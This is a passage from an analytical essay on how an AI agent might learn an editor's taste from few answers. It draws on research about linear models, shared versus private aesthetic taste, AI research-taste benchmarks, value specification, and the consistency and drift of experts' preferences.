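Every model described so far, apart from the neural network, depended on someone choosing and measuring the right features. In an example Dawes gives, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, scored them on several features and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the doctors' own feature scores did. The regression still needed the doctors' expertise to identify and score the features that mattered.

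The scale used to measure each feature also matters. In a study by Robert Libby, 43 loan officers predicted bankruptcies from five financial ratios, and 77% of them beat their models, an apparent exception to Goldberg's result. But some of the ratios had a few extreme values, and when Goldberg rescaled those ratios and refitted the models, 72% of the models beat the officers. An agent that measures essays by raw word count could have the same problem if a few essays are ten times as long as the rest.

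A weighted sum can closely approximate a rule of a different form as long as more of each feature is always better (or always worse), whatever the other features are. In Dawes's table, the value of an ellipse was ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k stood for size, elongation and greyness. This rule consists entirely of interactions, yet equal weights correlated with it at 0.97. But the fit holds only for cases like those already seen. Suppose an editor values three qualities of an essay by this rule. An essay that scores 3 on each is worth 27, and one that scores 12 on the first and 0 on the others is worth nothing. An equally weighted sum gives them 9 and 12, so it ranks the worthless essay higher. An agent that had learned only from essays with reasonably balanced scores would have had little evidence that this could happen.

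Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* started the debate between experts and formulas, described another kind of failure. A formula might give a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who learns that the professor has broken a leg should ignore that prediction. The broken leg is decisive, but such events are too rare to have a weight in the formula. For the editor, the equivalent might be plagiarism. If one essay in 500 is plagiarised, 30 comparisons between 60 different essays have only an 11% chance of including one, and ignoring plagiarism barely lowers a model's match rate. The agent has to know about such flaws beforehand or ask when something looks odd.

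People can also be too quick to see "broken legs", the exceptions that justify overriding a formula. Dawes recalls a hospital that stopped using Goldberg's formula for telling psychosis from neurosis because it made "obvious errors", although he knew of no clinician who had done better. An agent that overrides the editor's rule whenever an essay seems special will bring back the inconsistency that the rule removed.

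A model that ranks finished work also gives limited help in producing it. If the editor has preferred the shorter and more concrete headnote in every comparison, the highest-scoring headnote may be three words long. An agent choosing among existing essays mostly stays within the range the ratings covered, but one that writes to raise a score can leave that range immediately. Two headnotes can also score the same on every listed feature even though only one is good. Researchers succeeded in making pictures for particular people by using what those people had told them about their lives, without needing a formula for what they liked.

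### How many features to allow for

It is reasonable to assume about six features for one kind of decision, if a competent person has chosen them. Goldberg's clinicians had 11 cues, most of the laboratory tasks had two or three, and the fit was similar across that range. But even the best weights would probably match the editor on only 75% to 80% of comparisons, partly because the editor is inconsistent. This gap is in addition to the 5% error in the earlier example, which was the agent's error about the rule.

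Learning very precise weights is therefore a poor use of the editor's time. Learning only the direction of six features, meaning whether each counts for or against, takes six bits, or about 22 answers if a fifth of them are wrong. If the best weights would match 80% of the editor's comparisons, equal weights with the right directions would match about 73%. With thirty answers, even an agent that knew none of the directions at the start could learn them, and an agent that already knew the usual directions could use the answers to learn the weights.

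The larger risk is that the anthology needs several sets of weights. If choosing essays, cutting them, writing headnotes and ordering the contents each needed its own six weights, d would be 24. The agent would then need 104 error-free answers instead of the 26 in the earlier example, unless knowing the editor's taste in one kind of decision helped with the others.

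## How much taste is shared, and what a model already knows

Thirty answers would not be enough to determine several sets of weights if the agent knew nothing about the editor's taste. But an agent has usually read other anthologies and knows something about what editors generally prefer, so it needs fewer answers. If its prior assigns probability p to the editor's actual taste, identifying that taste takes about −log2 p bits, or that many correct answers to well-chosen two-way questions.

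An agent that knows little about anthologies might give the editor's taste a probability of 1 in 10 million, and would need about 23 answers. An agent that knows anthologists well might give the same taste a probability of 1 in 200, and would need fewer than eight. If a fifth of the answers are wrong, the numbers rise to about 84 and 28, so the 30 available answers would be enough only for the second agent.

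The better-informed agent needs fewer questions because it divides the possible tastes by probability rather than by number. It picks each question so that it considers both answers equally likely, and each answer then rules out half the remaining probability. A common taste holds a large share of the probability, so the agent reaches it in a few questions.

Probabilities have to add up to 1, however, so a prior that makes some tastes shorter to describe makes others longer. Without a prior, learning only the directions of the six features takes six bits. Suppose the agent believes that an editor has a 90% chance of leaning the usual way on each feature, independently of the others. Describing an editor who leans the usual way on all six then takes 0.9 bits, and describing one who departs from the norm on a single feature takes 4.1. Two departures take 7.3 bits, more than the six needed without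 a prior, and six departures take 20.

If the 90% figure is right, 89% of editors take fewer bits to describe with the prior than without it, and the average across all editors is 2.8 bits. If editors are evenly divided on every feature, the average rises to 10.4 bits, and the agent would have done better to assume nothing. How much a prior helps therefore depends on how much people's tastes have in common.

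### How far people agree

Psychologists who study attractiveness used to think that people largely agree about faces. Hönekopp (2006), in *Once more*, traced this belief to a misreading of Cronbach's alpha, a statistic for the reliability of an average over many raters. It can be high even when the raters disagree. If any two raters' scores correlate at r, the average over n raters has a reliability of

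n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With 47 raters and a correlation of only 0.2, this comes to 0.92.

Hönekopp's alternative has people rate the same pictures twice. Differences in how the pictures are rated count as shared taste if they hold for everyone, and as private taste if they hold for one person in both sessions but not for other people. Whatever changes between the sessions is noise. In three experiments with faces, private taste affected ratings about as much as shared taste.

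Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, applied the method to abstract art. They asked 95 women, mostly psychology students in Vienna, to rate 100 abstract artworks and 100 men's faces, and to rate them again a week later. Among those who rated by their own taste, private taste accounted for about 75% of stable taste in the artworks and 40% in the faces. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the published variances also imply how often an agent could predict which of two pictures one of these women would rate higher:

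| What the agent knows | Abstract artworks | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% |
| Everyone's average ratings | 64% | 75% |
| This person's own stable taste | 83% | 85% |

The average gives an agent most of what it could learn about a person's taste in faces, but less than half of what it could learn about their taste in abstract art. The remaining 19 percentage points for abstract art have to come from the person.

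Leder and colleagues told the other half of their participants to ignore their own taste and rate the pictures as people in general would. For the artworks, this lowered the private share only from 74% to 68%, because each participant had a different idea of what other people like. A human agent who sets aside their own taste but knows nothing about the principal's may just replace it with another private opinion.

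Taste in anthologies is probably closer to taste in artworks than to taste in faces. *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts* (Vessel, Maurer and colleagues, 2018) found more agreement about faces and natural landscapes than about buildings and paintings. *The interplay of objective and subjective factors in empirical aesthetics* (Chamberlain, 2022) gives the study's agreement figures as 66% for faces, 29% for landscapes, 12% for architecture and 8% for art. Each person's ratings were about equally consistent in all four categories, so noise does not explain the difference. According to the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' *Beautiful nature* (2018), agreement was also higher for faces and landscapes when people, instead of rating pictures, had to press keys rapidly to keep their favourites on the screen.

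Agreement also depends on which options people compare. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, a study that found little shared taste in voices, notes that Hönekopp's results for faces depended considerably on how varied the pictures were. In *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to choose between good and bad examples of book, brand and technical design. The experts agreed completely, as did all five AI models in the test, because the pairs were too easy. An editor's longlist also contains some easy pairs, but once the agent has removed the essays that any editor would reject, the remaining choices are those on which editors differ.

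Food provides the starkest contrast between individual judgments and their average. *TASTEBENCH* (Thomas, Patnaik and colleagues, 2026) used more than 21,000 evaluations of 215 plant-based foods by ordinary consumers, who rated how closely each food resembled the meat or dairy product it imitates. The tasters barely agreed, even though they were judging resemblance to a real product rather than how much they liked the food. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.077. The panel's average ranking was still stable, with a reliability of 0.825 between two halves of the panel. Both results are possible because, by the formula for averages, a correlation of only 0.077 between tasters gives an average over 50 tasters a reliability of about 0.81.

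The median taster ranked pairs of foods the same way as the average of the other tasters 65% of the time. The best AI system, which combined the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro with a statistical model, matched the panel on 66% of the same pairs and on 68% of all pairs. Thomas and colleagues reasonably conclude that it is competitive with one untrained taster. But even if an agent working for the median taster knew the panel's average exactly, it would predict only about 65% of that taster's rankings. In a quarter of the observations, agreement was 50% or less, but each observation covers only a few foods, so some of these tasters may have differed from the panel only by chance.

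*Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared*, a twin study, uses the term "taste-typicality" for how close a person's taste is to the norm. For abstract images, differences in typicality appeared to come entirely from people's environments, including the families they grew up in. An editor's background might therefore help an agent judge how far to rely on average taste when predicting the editor's.

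### Experts judging research proposals

Most of these raters had no special training in what they were judging. Experts who read the same work and use the same standards might agree more. Baig and colleagues tested this for AI safety research with their TASTE benchmark, which Anthropic published in August 2026.

The team began with 93 proposals that researchers had written for Anthropic's Fellows Program. From these, Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's models, inferred questions that could have motivated such proposals, and the team added some questions of its own. The model then wrote 135 new proposals in answer to 45 of the questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the new proposals from 1 to 5, with four reading each one. They scored alone first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

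Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair. The rise from 53% agreement before discussion to 68% afterwards came mostly from the second figure counting only preferences held with strong confidence, which were 65 of the 353 compared. Across all 353, agreement after discussion was 49%, slightly lower than before. Among preferences held with strong confidence, agreement rose from 59% to 68%, so discussion may have helped where the researchers felt sure, but the samples are small.

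Much of the disagreement had little to do with taste. Baig and colleagues used AI models to sort the disagreements in the transcripts by cause:

| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique would work | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of earlier work | 9% |
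| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far a proposal should answer its question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Only the 21% who weighed the same merits differently were clearly disagreeing about taste. Different expectations about a technique reflect foresight, since an experiment could settle them. Careful reading or a literature search could have resolved about another third of the disagreements. If an agent's principal disagrees with other experts, the agent should therefore check whether they all had the same facts before recording a difference in taste.

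The final benchmark has 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. In each pair, one strongly confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart, and no proposal appears in more than ten pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree with 77% of the answers. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so they took a score for each from researchers outside the original discussion and compared the two. They also give a more conventional estimate of 83%, which uses only the 50 of the 92 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

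Of the 19 AI models tested, Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%. The others ranged down to about 41%, and all of them were within two standard deviations of chance. Each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the benchmark can't reliably rank them. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the same proposals recur in different pairs. The human estimate also has a margin of about nine points, but a gap of 17 points is still hard to explain by chance alone.

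Part of the gap arose because the models had a wrong prior about what the researchers valued, and one change to the prompt corrected much of that error. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. That implies it got only about four right out of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question, far worse than guessing. The team told models not to judge a proposal by how well it answered its question, but the models' explanations suggest that they did so anyway on 42% of these pairs. When the team removed the question from the prompt, models improved by 17 points on the 18 pairs.

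Readers of the announcement objected that the comparison with humans was unfair. The researchers had discussed the proposals and revised their scores, while the models answered alone, and before the discussion the researchers had done no better than chance. The objection has merit, and some models might do better if they could debate. More time to reason is a partial substitute. It raised Fable 5 from 48% to 60%, but no other model improved consistently. Readers also thought that both the researchers and the models had too little information. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models could not search the web. A principal who had thought about a proposal for a day might be easier to predict, or might hold a different view.

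### Learning a field's verdict from its records

A field's published record combines thousands of judgements, much as the food panel's average combines tasters. Two groups have trained models on such records. Tong and colleagues used citations, and their best model picked the more cited of two papers in both presentation orders for 82.7% of pairs, up from 69.7% before training. GPT-5.4, a much more capable general model with no special training for the task, scored 81.6%. The test papers date from 2024 or earlier, so GPT-5.4 may have learned some of their reputations during its ordinary training. Such knowledge can't fully explain the trained model's success, because that model scored 83.1% on papers from 2025.

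The trained model also picked out the papers that reviewers at a machine-learning conference had scored higher (88.5% accuracy) and those that had attracted more attention online (86.3%). When Tong and colleagues trained the same kind of model on computer science alone, its accuracy still rose in mathematics, physics and other fields. Research communities therefore share some preferences across several measures and disciplines. These preferences may partly reflect good judgement, a liking for fashionable topics, or both.

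In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) argue that citations are a poor guide to what evaluators think at the time, because citations build up over years and depend on where a paper appeared. They used publication decisions instead. They reduced articles in eight social sciences to short pitches, without methods, results or names, and asked models which of four journal tiers had published each one, a task where random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

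In management research, 11 leading models averaged 31.1%. A panel of 48 journal editors and editorial board members averaged 36.2% individually, and their majority vote scored 41.6%. A small model trained on 4,479 earlier examples reached 59.2%. Across the eight fields, the best trained models scored from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology.

Gong and colleagues take this as evidence that general models lack evaluative judgement until they are trained on a field's decisions. Their own test on pairs supports a weaker conclusion. When asked which of two management pitches came from the higher tier, models that had not been trained on journal tiers were right 74% to 79% of the time. That training raised GPT-4.1's score from 76.0% to 84.3%. The general models could already pick the better pitch fairly well, but they did not place the boundaries between tiers where the field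 does. Six of the 11 never put an article in the bottom tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the articles in a single tier.

The human experts had a milder form of the same problem. Their agreement was close to chance on exact tiers (0.047, where 1 is perfect) but moderate on order (0.307). An agent can avoid much of this problem by asking the editor which of two essays is better instead of asking for marks out of five.

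The trained models were also more accurate when they were more confident. On the tenth of articles where their confidence was highest, they averaged 94.6% across the eight fields. An agent with similarly reliable confidence estimates could act alone where its prior is strong and ask questions only about the rest. The untrained GPT-5.5 was badly overconfident, so an agent can't simply rely on a general model's confidence. Priors also go out of date. A model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on recent management research, compared with 58.3% for the same kind of model with newer examples. The model trained on older articles put too many in the top tier because journals' standards had since risen.

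General models did far better on these pairs than on Baig and colleagues' proposals, probably in large part because of the options being compared. Published papers range from forgotten to famous, whereas the safety proposals all came from one model and had passed several rounds of filtering, and one researcher's preference decided each answer. This suggests that a model's general knowledge would help more in cutting a longlist of 400 essays to 80 than in choosing 40 of those 80. Knowledge of a field can still be a starting point for learning about one of its members. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model of quantum researchers in general adapts to each researcher from 15 comparisons.

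### Can a short description pick out human values?

There is a long-running dispute over the same question on a larger scale, about how much anyone would have to tell a powerful AI system about what people want. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, argued in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) that no short instruction is enough. He imagined a machine that brings about whatever its user specifies. A man asks for his mother to be far away from the burning building she is in, and the building explodes and throws her body into the distance. If he adds that she must be alive, she might survive with terrible injuries, and every further correction leaves other gaps. *Value is Fragile* (2009) added that even a nearly complete list of human values could lead to disaster. A mind with every human value except a dislike of boredom might replay one excellent experience forever.

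Language models changed the dispute, because they plainly have some grasp of what people value. In *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 could already judge outcomes much as an ordinary person would, so we were close to having a usable specification of human values. Yudkowsky replied that he had never doubted that a capable AI would understand human values, and that the hard part is making it act on them.

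How long a description needs to be depends on the recipient's prior. A dictionary with 100,000 entries fills thousands of pages, but 17 bits are enough to pick out an entry for someone who owns a copy. Yudkowsky's claim about complexity concerns the length of the whole dictionary, while the claim that a few words are enough concerns the length of a reference to something already in it. The length of the reference matters more for a loyal agent, which is already trying to do what the editor would like and only has to find out what that is.

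For shared standards, the evidence mostly favours the short reference. With only a brief prompt, untrained models ordered three-quarters or more of the management pitches correctly, and GPT-5.4 did even better on citations. Nobody had to write out what makes a management article good, and the editors who know best could not agree on it. Models needed thousands of examples to learn some shared standards, but a developer has to train for them only once, and every later principal benefits.

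A short reference can't convey private taste to an agent that doesn't already know what it refers to. For example, the phrase "what this editor would like" doesn't help a model that has never encountered the editor. About three-quarters of stable taste in abstract art is private. Private taste may still take little information to learn if it consists of unusual weights on familiar features, because the agent then needs only the weights. It takes much more if the editor cares about something that the model has no concept of or would never ask about.

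None of these results tests Yudkowsky's point about fragility. In all of them, models chose between existing options, where overlooking one value usually lowers accuracy by only a few points. The danger he described arises when a system searches for whatever scores highest. Tong and colleagues came closest to testing this when they trained a second model to propose research ideas that their citation model would rate highly. A panel of three other language models preferred its ideas to those of the untrained version for 81.5% of papers. But nobody carried out the ideas, and the panel's votes would not have revealed a flaw that both the panel and the citation model overlooked.

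## How consistent one expert's taste is

The best match rate any agent could reach, called the noise ceiling, depends on how often the principal would make the same choice again. Researchers can estimate this ceiling by having people judge the same items twice.

### From repeated choices to a noise ceiling

Suppose the editor has a settled preference between two essays, but departs from it with probability e each time they answer. Two answers agree if both follow the preference or both depart from it, so

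P(same answer twice) = (1 − e)² + e²

If an editor's answer is a lapse with probability e, an agent that always picks the essay the editor prefers matches any one answer with probability 1 − e. This is the noise ceiling. If the editor repeats 80% of their choices, e is about 0.11 and the ceiling is 89%. The ceiling is higher than the repeat rate because a lapse in either of the editor's two answers can make them differ, while the agent never lapses.

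A model can therefore match people's original answers more often than a second round of human answers does. In *CMI-RewardBench* (2026), people judged which of two pieces of music was more musical. New human judgements agreed with the original ones 75.2% of the time, while a model matched the original judgements 78% of the time. The new judgements came from different people, but the arithmetic is similar when one person judges twice.

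The table also shows how many answers would give the agent 26 bits, which is enough to describe a taste with six known features to within 5%.

| Choices that repeat | Departures from the settled preference (e) | Noise ceiling | Answers needed for 26 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3% | 97% | 31 |
| 90% | 5% | 95% | 37 |
| 80% | 11% | 89% | 53 |
| 68% | 20% | 80% | 93 |
| 60% | 28% | 72% | 174 |

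These ceilings are upper limits, because they assume that the editor is equally unreliable on every pair. Suppose the editor always gives the same answer on 60% of pairs and has no preference on the other 40%. Half of the answers on that 40% will repeat by chance, so the repeat rate is again 80%. But no agent can beat chance on those pairs, so the ceiling is also 80%. In general, the ceiling lies between the repeat rate and the figure in the table.

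In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants chose between two AI replies to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one written with personal information about them and one without. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later and preferred the same reply in 68.0% of them. They repeated strong preferences more often (73.9%) than slight ones (58.6%).

The paper's model predicted 72.8% of strong preferences for people whose answers it had not learned from. The ceiling for strong preferences is probably between 74% and 85%, so this result is better than it looks next to 100%. The range is rough because only 46 of the repeats began as strong preferences, which leaves a margin of about 13 points either way on the repeat rate. Participants could also answer "about the same" the second time, which would count as a change.

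### Professionals who judge the same thing twice

The best-known evidence on expert inconsistency is Robert Hodgson's 2008 study of a major US wine competition, in which judges tasted flights of 30 wines that included three samples from the same bottle. About one judge in ten scored all three within the same medal group. Another one in ten sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold.

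A follow-up paper, *How Expert are “Expert” Wine Judges?* (Hodgson, 2009), suggested that an expert should score at least 0.7 on weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect repetition. Fewer than 30% of the judges in that competition and in a second study met this standard. The threshold is Hodgson's own, and tasting 30 unlabelled wines in a row is harder than most editorial work, but a competition had trusted these judges to award medals.

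Pathologists have a firmer basis for their judgements, since a tumour has properties that don't depend on anyone's taste. In *Concordance and Reproducibility of Melanoma Staging*, Elmore, Elder and colleagues (2018) had 118 pathologists read the same glass slides twice, at least eight months apart, and sorted each diagnosis into one of five classes. A pathologist's two readings fell in the same class 59% of the time for the thinner invasive melanomas and 74% of the time for more advanced ones.

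The team then re-sorted the same readings under revised staging rules, which moved a thickness cutoff and dropped a criterion that pathologists find hard to judge, the presence of dividing cells. Agreement rose to 64% and 77%, although the second increase could be chance. The pathologists did not re-examine any slides, so the gain came entirely from the change in rules.

Experts can be much more consistent when the question is narrower. In *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer*, pathologists judged whether 15 tumour samples exceeded a fixed cutoff for the protein PD-L1, then judged them again on a second day. They repeated 95.9% of their verdicts with a cutoff of 1% and 91.4% with a cutoff of 50%. The short gap between readings and the choice of samples may have raised these figures. Still, an editor would probably judge more consistently whether a headnote explains who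 the writer was than whether it is good.

Essay marking is closer to the anthology, but researchers have rarely measured how consistent individual markers are. Cohen (2017), in *Estimating the Intra-Rater Reliability of Essay Raters*, cites a review in which only seven of 75 studies reported this consistency. Second readings cost money, and they are not fully independent of the first because a marker may remember the essay.

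Cohen instead infers one marker's consistency from the correlations between three markers' scores. If marker 1 correlates at 0.6 with both marker 2 and marker 3, and they correlate at 0.5 with each other, marker 1's reliability is 0.6 × 0.6 / 0.5, or 0.72. The method assumes that all three share an idea of what makes a good essay. If they don't, it counts private taste as inconsistency and gives too low a figure. To measure how consistent the editor is, an agent therefore has to ask the editor some questions twice.

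### Preferences for pictures

Pugach, Leder and Graham (2017), in *How Stable Are Human Aesthetic Preferences Across the Lifespan?*, asked 76 people aged 3 to 99 to rank four sets of eight pictures from least to most favourite. The sets contained painted and photographed portraits and landscapes. Two weeks later, participants ranked the same pictures again.

Undergraduates were the most consistent group. On average, each picture moved about 1.1 places between their two rankings, compared with 2.6 places for random rankings. The figure was 1.2 for adults aged 30 and over, 1.7 for the elderly group and 2.1 for children under seven. If the changes are normally distributed noise, the undergraduates kept about 80% of pairs in the same order, the elderly about 68% and the youngest children about 61%. An agent that knew an undergraduate's underlying taste exactly would then match about 86% of that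 person's choices between two pictures.

Pugach and colleagues are more pessimistic, and infer that the reliability of preferences falls rapidly within days. They also report an average rank correlation of only 0.27 across all participants. That is hard to reconcile with their finding that pictures moved 1.4 places on average across the whole sample, which would normally give a correlation of around 0.6. The rank changes are probably the better guide, since the team checked them against 100,000 simulated pairs of random rankings.

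Other studies fit the milder reading. Pugach and colleagues review an earlier experiment in which students' ratings of faces correlated at 0.74 over a week. In *Self-Relevance Predicts the Aesthetic Appeal of Real and Synthetic Artworks*, 33 people rated 20 artworks twice, and 75% of the variance in how much the works moved them was repeatable. That corresponds to a noise ceiling of about 83% for choices between two artworks.

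Memory of the first session could inflate all these figures, as Cohen warns for essays, but it doesn't seem to explain much of the stability in art rankings. Several studies found that people with dementia ranked pictures about as consistently as healthy people of the same age, even though they remembered far fewer of the pictures. More recently, *Aesthetic Preference for Negatively-Valenced Artworks Remains Stable in Pathological Aging* extended this work to art with unpleasant content.

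### Telling noise from drift

Momentary noise, such as tiredness or a careless reading, lowers agreement between an expert's two answers to the same question by about the same amount whether the answers are a day or six months apart. Drift is a lasting change in the preference itself, so it lowers agreement more as the gap grows.

Suppose the editor repeats 80% of choices from one day to the next, and over six months the settled preference reverses on 10% of pairs. The repeat rate after six months is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20%, or 74%. An agent that still relied on what it learned in the first week could match at most 81% of the editor's choices, down from 89%. Asking more questions in that first week would make the agent more certain of the old preferences but wouldn't reveal the new ones.

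Few studies have followed one person's taste for as long as the anthology takes. In one that Pugach and colleagues review, nine adults judged geometric shapes twice, about five months apart. Their two sets of preferences correlated at 0.6 to 0.7, not far below the 0.74 for faces after a week. If judgments of shapes are as noisy as judgments of faces, which nobody has checked, 10% to 20% of pairs would have permanently changed order. Another study found fairly strong consistency over about two years, but in only four people. On this thin evidence, noise accounts for more of the inconsistency than drift does over a typical project.

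Some drift comes from repeatedly judging the same things. In *Scaling preferences using probabilistic choice models*, people rated paintings before and after comparing them in pairs. The paintings' average ratings correlated at 0.92 across the two occasions, but people liked the paintings more the second time, and the increase differed between artists. The paper suggests familiarity may be the cause. An editor who has answered questions about the same ten essays for months may grow fond of some of them, even if the agent never tries to change the editor's mind.

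Outside influences can also change an expert's taste. *Stability and Variability in Aesthetic Experience* (Jacobsen and Beudt, 2017) reviews influences ranging from critical periods in personal development to faster-changing fashions. An adult editor's formative periods are mostly over, so fashion is more likely to change their taste during a six-month job. Choices that follow the current style, such as the tone of the jacket copy, will probably become outdated sooner than a preference for clear argument.

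The agent can't measure drift by repeating questions, because it would need roughly 400 repeats at each interval to distinguish a repeat rate of 74% from one of 80% with reasonable confidence. It could instead fit one rule to the early answers and another to the later ones, then compare their predictions. *Reliability of actual and predicted judgments across time* used this kind of comparison with 33 undergraduates, who rated the acceptability of 50 hypothetical utility plants twice, two weeks apart. But thirty answers are barely enough to fit one rule. The agent would do better to use a late question to check one of the twenty decisions that shape the book. If the editor no longer wants the anthology to argue a case, the agent should find out before it makes hundreds more choices based on the old preference.

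### Preferences that depend on the question

The noise ceiling assumes that the editor has a settled preference and sometimes departs from it. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often have no settled preference and construct one when asked, from whatever considerations seem relevant at the time. One sign of this is the preference reversal, in which people choose A over B but rate B higher when they judge each separately. If the editor does this, an agent that asks for ratings will learn a different taste from an agent that asks for comparisons.

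In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec made the related argument that the overall level of people's valuations can be arbitrary even when their ranking makes sense. They asked students whether they would buy various goods at a price taken from the last two digits of their social security number, then asked for the most they would pay. Students with higher digits offered considerably more, although the digits were irrelevant. Yet students' offers were orderly in relation to one another, with more for the better of two wines, for example.

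If the same is true of editing, the agent should be wary of asking for amounts. An editor asked "Should headnotes be about 300 words?" may settle on a higher number than one asked about 100, and will then apply it consistently, so repeating the question won't reveal the problem. The agent can avoid suggesting a number by showing the editor two headnotes of different lengths and asking which is better.

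*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies Slovic's argument to the ratings that developers use to train AI models. It distinguishes constructed preferences from what political scientists call non-attitudes, answers people give to be cooperative when they have no opinion. One rater scored an AI system's standard reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another gave scores of 87 and later 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. That rater may have found the answer balanced the first time and evasive the second, and both views are reasonable.

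The team classified 44 cases in which a person's scores for the same exchange differed by at least 15 points, and judged 57% to be non-attitudes and 32% to be constructed preferences. These figures cover only large changes, so they don't show how common either problem is among all ratings.

In a second dataset, raters judged the harmfulness of pairs of requests that meant the same thing but were worded differently, and 16.7% of their scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to an equivalent request in different technical language. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute such gaps to wording, but nobody in this dataset rated the same wording twice, so some of the difference may be ordinary noise.

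Direct evidence that experience makes people's preferences steadier is mixed. Defenders of stable preferences argue that people experienced in a field have already worked out what they want. An editor who has compiled five anthologies, for example, doesn't have to invent a view on slow openings. This is plausible, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many judgements, particularly between options of clearly different quality, probably rest on stable preferences.

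In *Inter-observer and intra-observer variability in immunohistochemical detection of endometrial stromal plasmacytes*, experienced observers agreed with their own earlier readings of tissue samples more than inexperienced observers did, but the technique mattered much more than experience. With a conventional technique, observers' weighted kappa for self-agreement was between 0.48 and 0.66. With a stain that made the relevant cells easier to see, it was at least 0.93 for all observers.

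*Aesthetic Evaluation of Digitally Reproduced Art Images* compared how much people liked art images after seeing them for a tenth of a second with how much they liked them after looking for as long as they wished. The two ratings correlated at 0.83 for laypeople but only 0.69 for art experts. Experts may notice more in a long look and revise their opinion for good reason, so this was not a pure test of consistency. Even so, given this result and the wine judges' results, an agent shouldn't assume that an experienced editor is consistent. Experience probably helps most where it has given the editor a definite criterion to apply.

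### When to average and when to copy

If the editor's inconsistency is momentary noise, the agent should average it out. Suppose the agent knows the editor's settled preference on all 1,980 of the smaller calls, and the editor departs from those preferences 11% of the time. An agent that imitated these lapses would go against the settled preference on about 220 calls. It would also match the editor's choices only 80% of the time, compared with 89% for an agent that always followed the settled preference, because its lapses would rarely coincide with the editor's.

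Averaging doesn't remove the effects of wording, because ten answers to the same slanted question share the same slant. The agent should vary the wording and the order of the options, and treat only the preferences that hold across these changes as the editor's taste. It should also give recent answers more weight, to account for drift. If the editor used to like long essays and now likes short ones, a plain average points to medium-length essays, which the editor may never have wanted.

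Averaging can also do harm when the inconsistency is deliberate. Suppose the editor picks the serious essay over the comic one only 70% of the time, because a good anthology needs some relief. An agent that always picks the serious essay matches the editor 70% of the time. An agent that picks at random in the editor's proportions matches only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). But the first agent produces a book of forty serious essays, while the second includes about twelve comic ones, which is much closer to what the editor had in mind. The best agent would learn that the editor chooses a comic essay after several serious ones, and so would match both the individual choices and the overall mix.

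Some inconsistent answers mean only that the editor has no preference, so the agent can pick whichever option makes the rest of the book easier to put together. But the answers may instead depend on a feature missing from the agent's list. Asking the editor why two answers differ may show which explanation is right, if the editor knows.

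## Whether experts can say what they want

An agent would need to ask far fewer questions if the editor could write down what makes a good anthology. The philosopher Michael Polanyi gave a reason to doubt this in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966): "we can know more than we can tell". People recognise faces and drive through traffic without being able to state the rules they follow. Philosophers call such knowledge tacit. If an editor's taste is tacit, the agent will learn more from the editor's choices than from their instructions.

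### Rules that experts struggled to supply

Engineers met this problem when they built expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to new cases. When Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of the field, suggested a rule to an expert, the expert would agree, then add that anyone who sees enough cases learns the rule isn't true. Dreyfus and Dreyfus, in *From Socrates to Expert Systems*, quote Feigenbaum's complaint that knowledge then "threatens to become ten thousand special cases". They compare these experts to Euthyphro, the prophet in Plato's dialogue who gives examples when Socrates asks what makes an act pious.

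Feigenbaum assumed that experts follow rules they have stopped noticing, but Dreyfus and Dreyfus think that experts mostly no longer follow rules. A learner driver changes gear at a set speed, while a more experienced one listens to the engine. People learn to recognize that sound better from a few examples than from any description. On this view, if an agent asks an editor "What do you mean by a slow opening?", the best answer the editor can give is five slow openings.

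D'Agapeyeff's *The nature of expertise and its elicitation for business expert systems*, however, suggests from one company's experience that questioning experts can be fairly simple, rather difficult or virtually impossible, depending on the expert and the expertise.

*A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois* (Michalski, Davis and colleagues, 1983) compared two sets of rules for diagnosing 17 diseases. One set came from plant pathologists' descriptions of how they make a diagnosis, and the other from a program that learned from a few hundred cases the pathologists had diagnosed. On 340 cases, the system's first diagnosis was correct 71.8% of the time with the stated rules and 97.6% with the learned ones. The stated rules included the right disease among their suggestions 96.9% of the time, so they were much better at narrowing down the possible diseases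 than at picking the right one.

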